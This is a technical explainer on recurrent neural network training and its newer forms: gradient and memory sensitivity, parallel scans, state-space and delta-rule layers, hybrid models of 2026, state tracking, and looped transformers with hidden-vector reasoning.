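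The state still passes forward from one window to the next, so the network can use information from before the current window. But training does not directly teach it to keep that information. If an answer depends on a word 200 steps back, outside the window, that word contributes nothing to the gradient. The network may still retain the word if it learned from examples with shorter gaps to keep words of that kind.

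Real-time recurrent learning avoids both the stored history and the window. As the network runs forwards, the method updates the derivative of the current state with respect to every weight at each step. In the three-step example, the new derivative is the previous state plus 0.5 times the old derivative, which gives 0, then 8, then 8. Multiplying the last value by −2, the derivative of the error, gives −16, the same gradient as before.

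The difficulty is the number of derivatives. A network with n units has n² recurrent weights, and each weight can affect every unit, so the method has to store about n³ derivatives. Updating each one takes about n multiplications, so updating them all takes about n⁴. Hochreiter gives the same figures in his thesis. For 1,000 units, the method stores a billion numbers and does a trillion multiplications at every step, whereas computing the next state takes about a million. Backpropagation through time would store a thousand numbers per step, so it would take a million steps to reach a billion.

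The method computes the same gradient, so its signals also vanish. In Hochreiter's test with matching symbols, it succeeded in up to 78 per cent of trials with a gap of 4 steps and in none with a gap of 10. If the weights change at every step, as they would in a system that learns during use, the derivatives are also slightly out of date, though the error is small if the weight changes are small.

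Tracking how each weight affects the network's state takes much less computation if each unit feeds back only into itself, because a recurrent weight then affects the state of only one unit. Bengio and colleagues (1994) mention a method of this kind that requires computation proportional to the number of weights, but they add that such networks are limited in what they can store.

### Why long memories make training unstable

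Recurrent networks can be hard to train over long sequences even when the signal stays the right size between steps. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) show in *Recurrent neural networks* that the longer a network remembers, the more sensitive it becomes to changes in its weights, even if its states are stable and the signal never grows. They call this the curse of memory.

Recurrent networks are hard to train over long sequences because the same weight acts at every step. Suppose a unit multiplies its state by λ and adds an input of 1 at each step. The state settles at 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 when λ is 0.99 and about 111 when λ is 0.991. The small increase in λ changes the result of each multiplication very little, but the effects accumulate in the state over many steps.

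The sensitivity also grows when the inputs are random. For independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, Zucchet and Orvieto's formulas give an average squared state of 1/(1 − λ²) and an average squared derivative with respect to λ of (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³. The table shows the square roots of these values.

| λ | Signal left after 100 steps | Typical size of the state | Typical sensitivity to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
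| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 501 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 22 | 15,800 |

Each time the memory gets about ten times longer, the state becomes about three times larger and the sensitivity about 31 times larger. The sensitivity is likely to grow even faster with text, because it rises faster when successive inputs resemble each other. A step size that suits a short memory can therefore be far too large for a long one, and reducing it to suit the long memory makes the rest of the network learn very slowly.

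Scaling down the inputs as λ approaches 1 keeps the size of the state constant, at least for independent inputs. The developer can also train a number ν instead of λ and compute λ as exp(−exp(ν)). The same small change in ν changes λ about 95 times less when λ is 0.999 than when it is 0.9, so λ moves in smaller steps where the network is most sensitive.

Zucchet and Orvieto tested these ideas by training linear recurrent networks to imitate another network with a long memory. A design with both corrections, in which each unit feeds back only into itself, did much better than a fully connected network with ten times as many weights. Most of the gain came from restricting the connections, which concentrates the sensitivity in a few weights. Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, can then take small steps for those weights and larger ones for the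 others. In a fully connected network, the sensitivity is spread over all the recurrent weights, so Adam has to take small steps for all of them.

This analysis may also explain part of the LSTM's success. Its forget gate changes more slowly as it approaches 1, and its input gate can scale down what enters the cell. In a test on ordinary sentences, gradients in a closely related gated network stayed about the same size however long its memory was. But the test used only untrained networks, and the theory assumes a linear network without connections between units. The theory also covers only how easily a network learns, not how much it can remember.

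### Why each step has to wait for the last

Even with perfect gradients, a recurrent network would be slow to train because it has to compute its states one after another, and the backward pass has to repeat the steps in reverse. At 10 microseconds a step, the two passes would take about 82 milliseconds for a text of 4,096 tokens, no matter how many processors were available.

None of the remedies for gradient problems removes the need to finish each step before starting the next. An LSTM's gates depend on its previous output, so it can't compute them for step 500 until it has finished step 499. Truncation shortens the backward pass but not the forward one. A developer could cut the text into pieces, start each with an empty state and process them in parallel, but then no information would pass between the pieces.

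Attention also shortens the path of the training signal. An error at token 1,000 can reach token 1 through a single attention link, while in a recurrent network it must pass back through 999 steps. Transformers therefore eased both problems, though for language the faster training was probably more important. LSTMs could already learn across hundreds of steps, at least on simple tasks, but they could not make full use of the parallel chips that developers needed to train on trillions of tokens.

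Because a recurrent network applies a nonlinear function f at each step, it generally can't compute state 500 without first computing state 499. A linear recurrence omits f, so each state is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the hardware can compute all these sums in parallel.

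## Recurrent designs that can be trained in parallel

Suppose one step of a recurrence multiplies the state by a₁ and adds b₁, and the next multiplies it by a₂ and adds b₂. Together they turn a state h into

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which is again one multiplication and one addition. The hardware can therefore work out what a stretch of text does to the state before it knows the state at the start of that stretch.

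A network that halves its state and adds the input at each step goes through the states 8, 4, 6 and 9 if it starts at 0 and the inputs are 8, 0, 4 and 6. One processor can combine the first two steps into h/4 + 4, where h is the state before the combined steps, while another combines the last two into h/4 + 8. Joining these gives h/16 + 9, which is 9 when h is 0. This doesn't work for a network that applies tanh at every step, because a tanh inside another tanh doesn't simplify to a single tanh.

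A parallel scan computes the states at all positions in a series of rounds. In the first round, each position combines its own update with the one before it, so its summary covers two steps. In the next round, it combines that summary with the one from two positions back, so it covers four. The coverage doubles each round, so a text of T tokens takes about log₂ T rounds, or 12 for 4,096 tokens. The backward pass can also use a scan, because the gradient at each step is a linear function of the gradient at the step after it. At 10 microseconds a round, and with enough processors, the two passes would take 0.24 milliseconds, instead of 82 milliseconds when computing one step at a time.

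Combining updates can take a lot of computation. In a network with 1,000 units, each a is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, and multiplying two such tables takes about a billion multiplications. If each unit feeds back only into itself, the table is diagonal (zero everywhere off the diagonal) and the product takes only 1,000 multiplications. Most linear recurrent designs therefore use diagonal tables or others with a simple structure. Zucchet and Orvieto found that restricting the connections in this way also makes long memories easier to train.

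### From S4 to Mamba

S4, one of a family called state-space models, was introduced by Albert Gu and colleagues in 2021 and uses the same linear update at every step. In the halving example, the current input counts in full, the previous one counts half and the one before that a quarter. These shares depend only on distance, so the hardware can apply them to the whole text at once. But like leaky units, an S4 layer can't keep an important word and drop the unimportant one next to it.

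Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, computes the update from the current input, so a layer can keep its state at one token and let it fade at another. Its gates work much like those of an LSTM but don't depend on the previous output, so a layer can compute all of them before running the scan. However, this means that what a layer keeps can't depend on what its state already contains.

Later designs have a much larger state. For each token, the layer computes a key, a value and a query, all of them vectors, as an attention layer does. The state is a table S, and the simplest rule adds each new pair to it:

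S ← S + vkᵀ

To look up a value, the layer multiplies S by the query. If the query matches a stored key of length 1, the result is that key's value plus a contribution from every other key that overlaps with it. This rule is called linear attention. Mamba-2, from 2024, also multiplies the old table by a number between 0 and 1 at each step.

### Overwriting inside the state

These layers also forget within a single document, because a table of fixed size can't hold an unlimited text. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out that a table can hold no more perpendicular keys than there are entries in a key. Any further keys must overlap with earlier ones.

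The delta rule deals with overlap by correcting the table instead of just adding to it:

S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

The table currently returns Sk for the key, so its error is Sk − v, and β sets how much of that error to remove. The update is a step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with β as the step size and the table in place of the weights. A network called DeltaNet uses this rule.

The delta rule therefore overwrites old information for the same reason that ordinary training does. Suppose the layer stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 0 under (0.8, 0.6), the same inputs and answers as in the two-weight model. With β = 1, a single correction changes the table from (1, 0) to (0.36, −0.48), the same weights that training on task B reached. The table then returns 0.36 for the first key instead of 1.

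| Rule for the second update | First key (stored value 1) | Second key (stored value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Add only | 1 | 0.8 |
| Halve the table, then add | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Halve the table, then delta rule, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0 |

Adding keeps the first answer intact only because the second value is 0. In general, adding pairs with overlapping keys distorts the answers for all of them, whichever came first. The delta rule with β = 1 always gets the newest pair right, but it can distort the answers for older ones.

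Gates let the network control how much it forgets. DeltaNet changes the table in only one direction per token, so it clears old material slowly when a text moves to a new subject. Mamba-2 can clear everything quickly, but it has to weaken all its stored pairs equally. Yang and colleagues combined the two in Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies the old table by a gate α before applying the delta rule. This update empties the table when α is near 0 and becomes the plain delta rule as α approaches 1.

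Models of all three designs, each with 1.3 billion weights, had to find a piece of information hidden in a long text. When the target was a number in a text of about 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet found it 92 per cent of the time, Mamba-2 56 per cent and DeltaNet 19 per cent. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet fell to 30 per cent. In an easier test with a hidden passkey, DeltaNet, which has no gate, scored 99 per cent at 8,000 tokens and Gated DeltaNet 92, so a gate can also discard something the model will need.

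Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a separate gate for each position in the key, so a layer can preserve some features of the text while clearing others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that a single number, β, still controls the strength of each new correction.

Memory of this kind has one advantage over ordinary weights, which is that pretraining adjusts how the layer computes its keys and gates. The layer can therefore learn to give unrelated facts nearly perpendicular keys and to forget mostly what it won't use. When a developer fine-tunes a network on a new task, no earlier training has kept the inputs of the old and new tasks from interfering with each other.

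### Layers that learn while they read

Since the delta rule is a training step, the state can be seen as a small model that trains on the text as the network reads it. Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, is designed around this idea. The state is either a single table or a small two-layer network. At each token, the layer takes a gradient step that makes the state better at producing the token's value from its key. Ordinary pretraining sets the rest of the network, including how it forms the keys and values.

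Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, uses a multilayer network as its memory. It measures surprise by the size of the gradient, so a token that the memory already predicts well changes the memory very little. Titans also carries over part of the previous update, because the tokens after a surprising one may matter too, and a gate shrinks old memories.

A memory with several layers can store more complicated relations than a table, but its updates no longer form a linear recurrence. To keep training parallel, these designs compute the gradients for a batch of tokens from the memory as it stood at the start of the batch, which weakens the correction. If both pairs in the example fall into one batch that starts with an empty table, the first contributes (1, 0) and the second contributes nothing, because an empty table already returns 0. The result is the same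 as with plain addition, and the second key returns 0.8.

Such a layer learns during use, but what it learns normally lasts only as long as the context. A developer could save the memory and load it for the next conversation, but it would still have a fixed size, and new information would keep overwriting old.

### Hybrid models in 2026

Several of the largest open models of 2026 consist mostly of recurrent layers. The model card for Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 92 layers in a repeating pattern of three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, for a total of 69 recurrent layers and 23 attention layers. Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, lists 69 recurrent layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers of ordinary attention in a compressed form. NVIDIA (2026) describes Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion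 weights, as a hybrid of Mamba-2 and a transformer.

LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post from the group behind the SGLang software for running models, reports that Qwen has combined Gated DeltaNet with attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. Flash-Next, an early preview of Qwen4, keeps the recurrent layers and reduces the computation in the attention layers by applying them only to selected parts of the text. Developers of closed models rarely publish such details, so it's hard to know how common hybrids are among those models.

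The main benefit is that long texts take less memory. Based on the figures on Qwen's card, each Gated DeltaNet layer has a state of 128 tables of 128 by 128 numbers, or about 2.1 million numbers. An attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, so it reaches the same size after 1,024 tokens. At the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens, it stores 256 times as much as a Gated DeltaNet layer. At that length, the whole model would need about 49 billion numbers if every layer used attention, while the hybrid needs 12.5 billion.

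The same figures show why Qwen keeps some attention layers. A table with keys of length 128 can hold at most 128 perpendicular keys, or one for every 2,048 tokens at full context length. An attention layer stores every token separately, so it can still look up an exact name or number. Using attention in a quarter of the layers seems to be enough for this. In a test with eight similar items hidden in texts of up to 256,000 tokens, Qwen reports that the official version of the model scored 92.9 per cent, compared with 93.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

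*Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) goes further, claiming that a hybrid performs better than full attention while using less computation. A test model with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each token, beat a full-attention model trained with the same recipe on every task in the comparison. It also generated text up to six times faster at a context of a million tokens. However, the developer, Moonshot AI, was testing its own design, and the test model was of modest size. Moonshot decided to build its largest model this way, which suggests that it believes the result, though lower running costs alone might have been reason enough.

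The model reads and rewrites its whole fixed-size state at every token, which takes time. Storing the state's numbers with fewer digits makes this faster, but the rounding errors build up because each state depends on the last. *LeapQuant* (Stoica, 2026) reduces these errors by rounding the state only once per window of tokens and keeping the largest outliers at high precision. With 8-bit states, models ran about 1.5 times faster overall and lost almost no accuracy.

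### Changing states that linear recurrences cannot track

Leaving out the nonlinear function also limits what a recurrent layer can compute. Suppose a text describes a long series of swaps between five people standing in a row. To work out who ends up where, a reader has to apply the swaps in order. If A, B and C stand in a row, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B, C, A, while the opposite order gives C, A, B.

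A standard recurrent network can do this with a single layer, because it can store the current arrangement in its state and update it after each swap. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long text. The same is true of transformers. The proof depends on the conjecture, which most complexity theorists accept, that some problems solvable in a number of parallel rounds proportional to log T can't be solved in a fixed number of rounds.

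S4 and Mamba have this limit because their updates are too simple. S4 multiplies the state by the same table at every step, so many steps amount to multiplying by a power of that table. Mamba's tables are diagonal, so many steps amount to products of ordinary numbers, which are the same in any order. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute either of these. Mixing Mamba layers with attention, as Nemotron 3 Ultra does, therefore doesn't remove the limit.

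Merrill and colleagues argue that the same structure appears when a model has to evaluate code, follow objects through a story, or track a chess game from a list of starting and target squares. They measured how many layers each design needed to get at least 90 per cent of sequences entirely right. A recurrent network needed one layer at every length, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, even on a simpler task that the theory does not rule out for them.

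The limit is less restrictive in practice. A model with dozens of layers can handle a fair number of swaps. The theorem also applies only to a single pass through the network, so a model that writes a chain of thought can avoid the limit by writing down the arrangement after each swap and reading it back.

Merrill and colleagues also tested a fix in which the current token determines every entry of the table. This keeps the recurrence linear, so a scan still works, and one layer learned the task at all lengths. But multiplying full tables takes a lot of compute, and long products of them can make gradients vanish or explode. The paper leaves open whether such a model is practical at the scale of a large language model.

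### Negative eigenvalues

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, found a fix for part of the problem that takes much less computation. They started from parity, an even simpler task in which the model must say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. This is equivalent to tracking whether a light is on or off as someone flips its switch.

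A single number can track parity if each 1 multiplies the state by −1 and then adds 1, while each 0 leaves it alone. Starting from 0, a string of ones gives the states 1, 0, 1, 0. But Mamba only multiplies by factors between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, a string of ones gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the states approach 2 until rounding makes them identical. Grazzi and colleagues prove that any linear recurrent network of this kind fails at parity on long enough strings if the matrices that multiply its state never have negative or complex eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions).

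DeltaNet has the same weakness, since its factors also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the state is (5, 2) and the key is (0.71, −0.71). With β = 1, DeltaNet removes the part of the state that lies along the key, which leaves (3.5, 3.5) and erases the difference between the two numbers. Doubling the amount removed gives (2, 5), which swaps them instead. This change extends the range of the factors to −1 to 1 and requires no extra computation. The state still can't blow up, because no factor is larger than 1 in size.

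Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba, factors 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba, factors −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet, factors 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
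| DeltaNet, factors −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

These results are the best of three runs, so they show what the models can learn but not how reliably they learn it. One layer of the modified DeltaNet also learned to track five objects when each token swapped at most two of them. When a token could rearrange all five at once, every model failed before the sequences reached 30 tokens. Rearranging five objects can take four swaps, and DeltaNet performs one per token. Performing several per token would solve this in principle, but the computation would grow in proportion to the number of swaps.

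The benefit for ordinary language is less clear. Modified DeltaNets with up to 1.3 billion weights trained stably and predicted code and mathematics somewhat better, but their average score on standard language tests stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues mention the wider range only in a footnote, and it doesn't appear in the model cards of Qwen3.8 or Kimi K3. Research continues; *Complex KDA* (2026), for example, aims to make Kimi Delta Attention more expressive.

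### Training nonlinear recurrences in parallel

Another approach keeps the nonlinear function but computes the states differently. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) treats the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations and solves it with Newton's method. The method starts with a guess for every state and replaces the nonlinear function at each step with a linear approximation around that guess. A parallel scan solves the resulting linear recurrence, which gives a better guess, and the process repeats.

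Suppose the new state is the tanh of the old state plus the input, and the inputs are 1, 0, 0. The true states are 0.762, 0.642 and 0.566. If the initial guess is 0 for all three states, the first round gives 0.762 for each. The second round gives 0.762, 0.642 and 0.572, and the third gives the true states exactly.

Newton's method is guaranteed to find the answer within as many iterations as there are steps, but on a long text that many iterations would be slower than computing the states in order, so the method is only useful if a few are enough. For the networks that Danieli and colleagues tested, three were always enough, so 4,096 tokens would take three scans of 12 rounds each instead of 4,096 steps. They warn that anyone who designs a new network has to check this again.

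The scans also have to multiply tables that describe how each state depends on the previous one, which would take far too much computation with full tables. Danieli and colleagues therefore modified the LSTM and a related network, the GRU, so that these tables have a simple structure, much like Mamba's. This change may sacrifice some of the expressive power that makes nonlinear recurrence attractive, since a full LSTM lets every unit affect every other unit at each step.

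ParaRNN ran up to 665 times faster than a naive step-by-step computation of the same networks. This doesn't mean it is faster than a transformer, which never needed step-by-step computation in training. More importantly, Danieli and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 7 billion weights that predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size. Step-by-step computation is therefore no longer a decisive obstacle to training nonlinear recurrent networks at that scale, though Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 are each more than 300 times larger.

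## Transformers that repeat their layers

The recurrent layers described so far carry a state from one token to the next. A transformer can also be recurrent in depth, meaning each token passes through the same layers several times before the model makes a prediction. Researchers call such a model a looped transformer. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019.

Many designs loop only the middle layers. The effective depth, or the number of layers a token passes through in total, is then

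effective depth = first layers + loops × looped layers + last layers

A four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times has an effective depth of 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8, so it does the computation of eight layers while storing the weights of only four.

Repeating layers keeps the transformer's speed advantage in training, since each pass through a layer still processes all the tokens at once. But the gradient passes back through the same weights once per loop, so it can vanish or explode as it does in a recurrent network.

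### An eight-layer model with a depth of 132

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a looped transformer called Huginn. It has 3.5 billion weights but only eight layers, and the middle four repeat. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers, compared with 96 for GPT-3.

The first two layers turn the text into a set of vectors, e. The loop starts from a state of random numbers, s₀, and repeatedly computes

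sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where R stands for the four looped layers. The last two layers turn the final state into a prediction. Because e enters again on every loop, the state can settle on a result that depends on the text and not on the random start. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which also has to consult the data at every step.

During training, the researchers chose the number of loops at random so that the model would work at many depths. The average was about 32, and by their formula roughly 5 per cent of the draws were above 64. To save memory, they sent the training signal back through only the last eight loops, a form of truncated backpropagation. The first two layers still received a signal because their output, e, enters each of those eight loops.

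Two attempts failed before this worked. In one, repeated mixing made the vectors for all the tokens in a text nearly identical. In the other, the model learned not to use the incoming state, so it predicted text equally well with one loop and with 32. Geiping and colleagues fixed these problems by rescaling the vectors at more points within each layer and lowering the learning rate.

The table gives the finished model's scores in per cent. ARC-Easy and SciQ contain science questions, MMLU covers academic subjects, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Random guessing would score 25 on each.

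| Loops | ARC-Easy | SciQ | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 84.8 | 23.3 | 36.1 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 24.9 | 45.1 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 93.6 | 29.2 | 48.7 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 93.5 | 31.4 | 65.2 |

On the science questions, most of the gain comes in the first eight loops. The jump in the HellaSwag score between 16 and 32 loops is odd given the same paper's statement that the score nearly peaks at eight, so the last row may use a different scoring rule. The effect is largest on grade-school maths problems, where the model gets none right with one loop and 42 per cent right with 32, under the more lenient of two marking rules.

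The useful number of loops also depends on the input. On a harder set of science questions, the model stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when given only the question, but kept improving until about 32 when the context also contained 25 to 50 solved examples.

These gains require a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training a transformer with 32 billion weights would. Huginn scored about as well as OLMo-7B, an older model with 7 billion weights that was trained on three times as much text. On these figures, Huginn used about one and a half times as much computation in total for similar scores. Its data mixture was largely untested, and a better one might have closed the gap, but the clear saving was in memory.

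### Keeping the loop stable

Huginn's failed runs were typical of looped models, and several papers in 2026 set out to make training more reliable. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced much of the instability to the way a loop combines its state with the text. If one leaves out the nonlinear part of the layers, each loop computes

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e

This is a linear recurrence over loops instead of tokens, so the state grows with every loop if A multiplies it by a factor above 1. Earlier designs either fixed the factor at 1 or learned it during training, and in the runs that broke down it had reached 1 or more. Parcae computes each factor with an exponential that keeps it between 0 and 1, much like the correction that Zucchet and Orvieto use for long memories. With this change, the model could be trained at a learning rate five times as high as the unmodified design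 could.

Looped weights also cause problems in training because a single training step changes the layer on every loop, and the effects add up. *DeepLoop* (2026) compensates by giving a token's existing vector more weight relative to what each layer adds. At an effective depth of N, it multiplies the existing vector by √(2N) and scales certain starting weights by 1/√(8N). For a depth of 12, these factors are 4.9 and 0.10. The corresponding rule for layers with separate weights uses fourth roots, which gives 2.2 and 0.32. The largest model used to test *DeepLoop* was GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million weights. *Loop-μP* (2026) proposes another scaling rule, meant to let developers tune a model at one loop count and reuse the settings at a higher one.

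Without such corrections, even a moderate number of loops can harm performance. In experiments by Fu and colleagues (2026), plain looped models with 318 million weights reportedly got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could be trained with twelve.

A stable model doesn't necessarily benefit from more loops than it had in training. When Prairie and colleagues ran their models for up to twice the usual number, the improvement levelled off near the number used in training. A developer who wants 64 useful loops may therefore have to pay to train the model with about that many.

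### Why large models use few loops

The largest looped models with published designs use fewer loops than Huginn did.

| Model | Year | Weights | Loops in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average |
| Ouro | 2025 | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 8, later 4 |
| Parcae | 2026 | up to 1.3 billion | 8 on average |
| Loopie | 2026 | 6 and 20 billion | 2 |

Unstable training can limit how many times a model repeats its layers. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) began training Ouro with eight loops but cut the number to four after sudden jumps in the loss. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, so four loops give the larger model, which has 48 layers, an effective depth of 192.

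Ouro can also stop early on easy tokens. After each loop, a small gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. If that probability is 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the probability of having stopped by then is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 on this cumulative probability, the model would stop after two loops.

The larger Ouro model matched or beat Qwen3-8B on several reasoning tests, although Qwen3-8B has three times as many weights and was trained on more than four times as much text. Ouro runs its layers four times, so it does about as much computation per token as a 10-billion-weight model, which makes the comparison fairer than the difference in size suggests. The two models were also trained on different data, and Ouro's later training included many worked questions and answers. This may explain part of its lead in maths, where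 it scored 91 per cent on one test against Qwen3's 62.

The extra computation from looping matters more as models grow. Looping an entire model four times roughly quadruples the computation needed to train it, and a developer could use that computation to train a larger model instead. Parcae's 770-million-weight version nearly matched an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion weights, scoring 25.1 to the transformer's 25.5 on a collection of language tests. But Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it makes 3.3 times as many layer passes as an ordinary model of its size. The larger transformer has only 1.7 times as many weights, so it reaches about the same quality with less computation.

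Loopie is the most serious attempt to beat ordinary transformers on these terms. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, started from a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights and 48 layers. They halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. Storing fewer layers freed memory during training, so each chip could process twice as much text at once, which made training faster. They then enlarged the model until each training step took as long as before. The result had 20 billion weights and 27 layers, for an effective depth of 54.

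Huginn and Ouro go through all their looped layers before starting again, in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Loopie repeats each layer immediately, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. In a test of the smaller Loopie model, Loopie's order did slightly worse at first but overtook the other order after about 1.2 trillion tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest that a layer can more easily do two similar jobs in a row than two jobs at very different depths.

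In a comparison over 800 billion tokens, Loopie overtook the 30-billion-weight model after about 600 billion. Gao and colleagues call the comparison compute-matched, but they matched training time, and they estimate that Loopie does about 42 per cent more arithmetic per token. The gain is useful to anyone who pays for chips by the hour, but it may depend on the hardware, and it does not show that repeating a layer is as good as adding a new one.

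They also found that extra loops in a small model helped most, relative to adding layers, at two loops. Prairie and colleagues' results are less discouraging for models that have to stay small. For a model with 140 million weights, the best number of loops rose from 2 to 10 as the computation budget grew 64-fold. At the smallest budget, an unlooped model that used the same computation to train on more text did slightly better. At the largest, the looped model scored 16.2 and the unlooped one 15.0. Looping makes sense when a model has to fit on a phone and has already trained on plenty of text, but adding weights is better when there is room for them.

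Loops also slow the finished model down. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop adds another full pass through the looped layers and, in standard software, another set of stored keys and values for every token. The extra memory use may be avoidable, since Huginn did no worse on a conversation test when it kept only four sets and overwrote the older ones. The delay remains, because each loop can't start until the previous one finishes.

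The limit of two loops may not last. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a recipe for training mixture-of-experts models with more than two loops, but its models have about 100 million to 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than Loopie.

### What extra depth adds

Merrill and colleagues' result about tracking swaps applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can do such tasks if their depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. The proof covers transformers that reuse the same layers, so a looped model can reach the necessary depth by running more loops on longer texts.

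A model can track a series of swaps by combining them in rounds, as a parallel scan does, so doubling the length of the series adds only one round. The same approach can determine whether a chain of roads connects two towns, since each round doubles the length of the routes the model has checked. Under standard conjectures, no fixed-depth transformer can solve this problem for maps of every size.

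In the same paper's experiments, the depth needed for successful training closely matched the theory on tasks of the first kind. This is encouraging, because a model that could represent a solution might still have failed to learn it. But looping a fixed number of times only gives a model a larger fixed depth, so Ouro with four loops has the same kind of limit as an ordinary model with 192 layers.

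Extra loops do little to increase how many facts a model stores. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and unlooped models both stored about two bits of knowledge per weight, but looping made models much better at combining facts. Huginn fits this pattern: its score on a set of science questions rose from 38 to 49 per cent when the prompt included a relevant fact, nearly closing the gap with several models that had scored higher without the fact.

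### Looping a finished model

It would be much cheaper to add loops to an existing model without retraining it. *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, a 2026 paper, does this by running a few middle layers several times but taking only part of a step each time:

x ← x + (1/K)(g(x) − x)

Here x is a token's vector, g(x) is the chosen layers' output for x, and K is the number of passes. If one ordinary pass would add 0.4 to some number in the vector, two would add about 0.8. Two half-steps add about 0.4, the size of change the later layers were trained on, but the model calculates the second half-step from the updated vector.

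The gains were small, and smaller for the larger model. The paper reports an improvement of 2.6 percentage points on academic questions for a model with 4 billion weights and at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion, according to Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*. In October 2026, Digisensus tested looping on two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and the 125-billion-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It tried dozens of combinations of layers and loop counts on each and found no improvement beyond chance. Looping the first four layers of the 27B model cut its score from 61 to 11 per cent.

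Flash-Next often begins its answer with a word such as "To". Looping made it more likely to begin with an answer letter, right or wrong, which raised the probability of the correct letter and at first looked like an improvement. The gain nearly disappeared once Digisensus compared only the letters' probabilities with one another.

The benchmarks were mostly tests of knowledge, and the 27B model had to answer without a chain of thought. Looping might help more with problems that take many steps. Still, ordinary training doesn't prepare a layer to receive its own output, so there is little reason to expect large gains without retraining.

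### Passing hidden vectors from token to token

Some transformers are recurrent along the text instead of through repeated layers. The best-known example is Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta and elsewhere introduced in 2024. When a model writes a chain of thought, it normally reduces its final vector to a single token at each step. Coconut feeds the vector itself back in as the next input, so the model can carry forward information that no single word would express. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that these hidden thoughts take up places in the context, while extra loops through the layers do not.

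Passing a model's final vector to the next token can make the chain of hidden computation much longer than looping its layers does. Huginn with 32 loops has an effective depth of 132 at every token, however long its answer is. If a 16-layer model passes its final vector forward at every token, the chain runs through 16,000 layers after 1,000 tokens.

Reasoning in hidden thoughts also brings back the training problem that transformers had avoided, because the model has to compute the thoughts one after another. Human writing contains no examples of hidden thoughts, so unlike a written token, a hidden vector has no target of its own and can be trained only through its effect on later words. Coconut therefore starts from written reasoning and replaces the written steps with hidden ones in stages. Looping in depth does not need examples of reasoning, because the model can train on ordinary text.

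*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-led paper, offers a partial solution to both difficulties. Its models pass their final vector from each token to the next. During training, the model processes all positions in parallel, using the vectors from its previous pass as estimates of what each position should receive. It repeats this one to four times. ParaRNN also starts from a guess and corrects it, but it continues until the states are accurate, while this method stops at an approximation. The model learns its hidden steps from ordinary next-token prediction, so it needs no written reasoning to copy.

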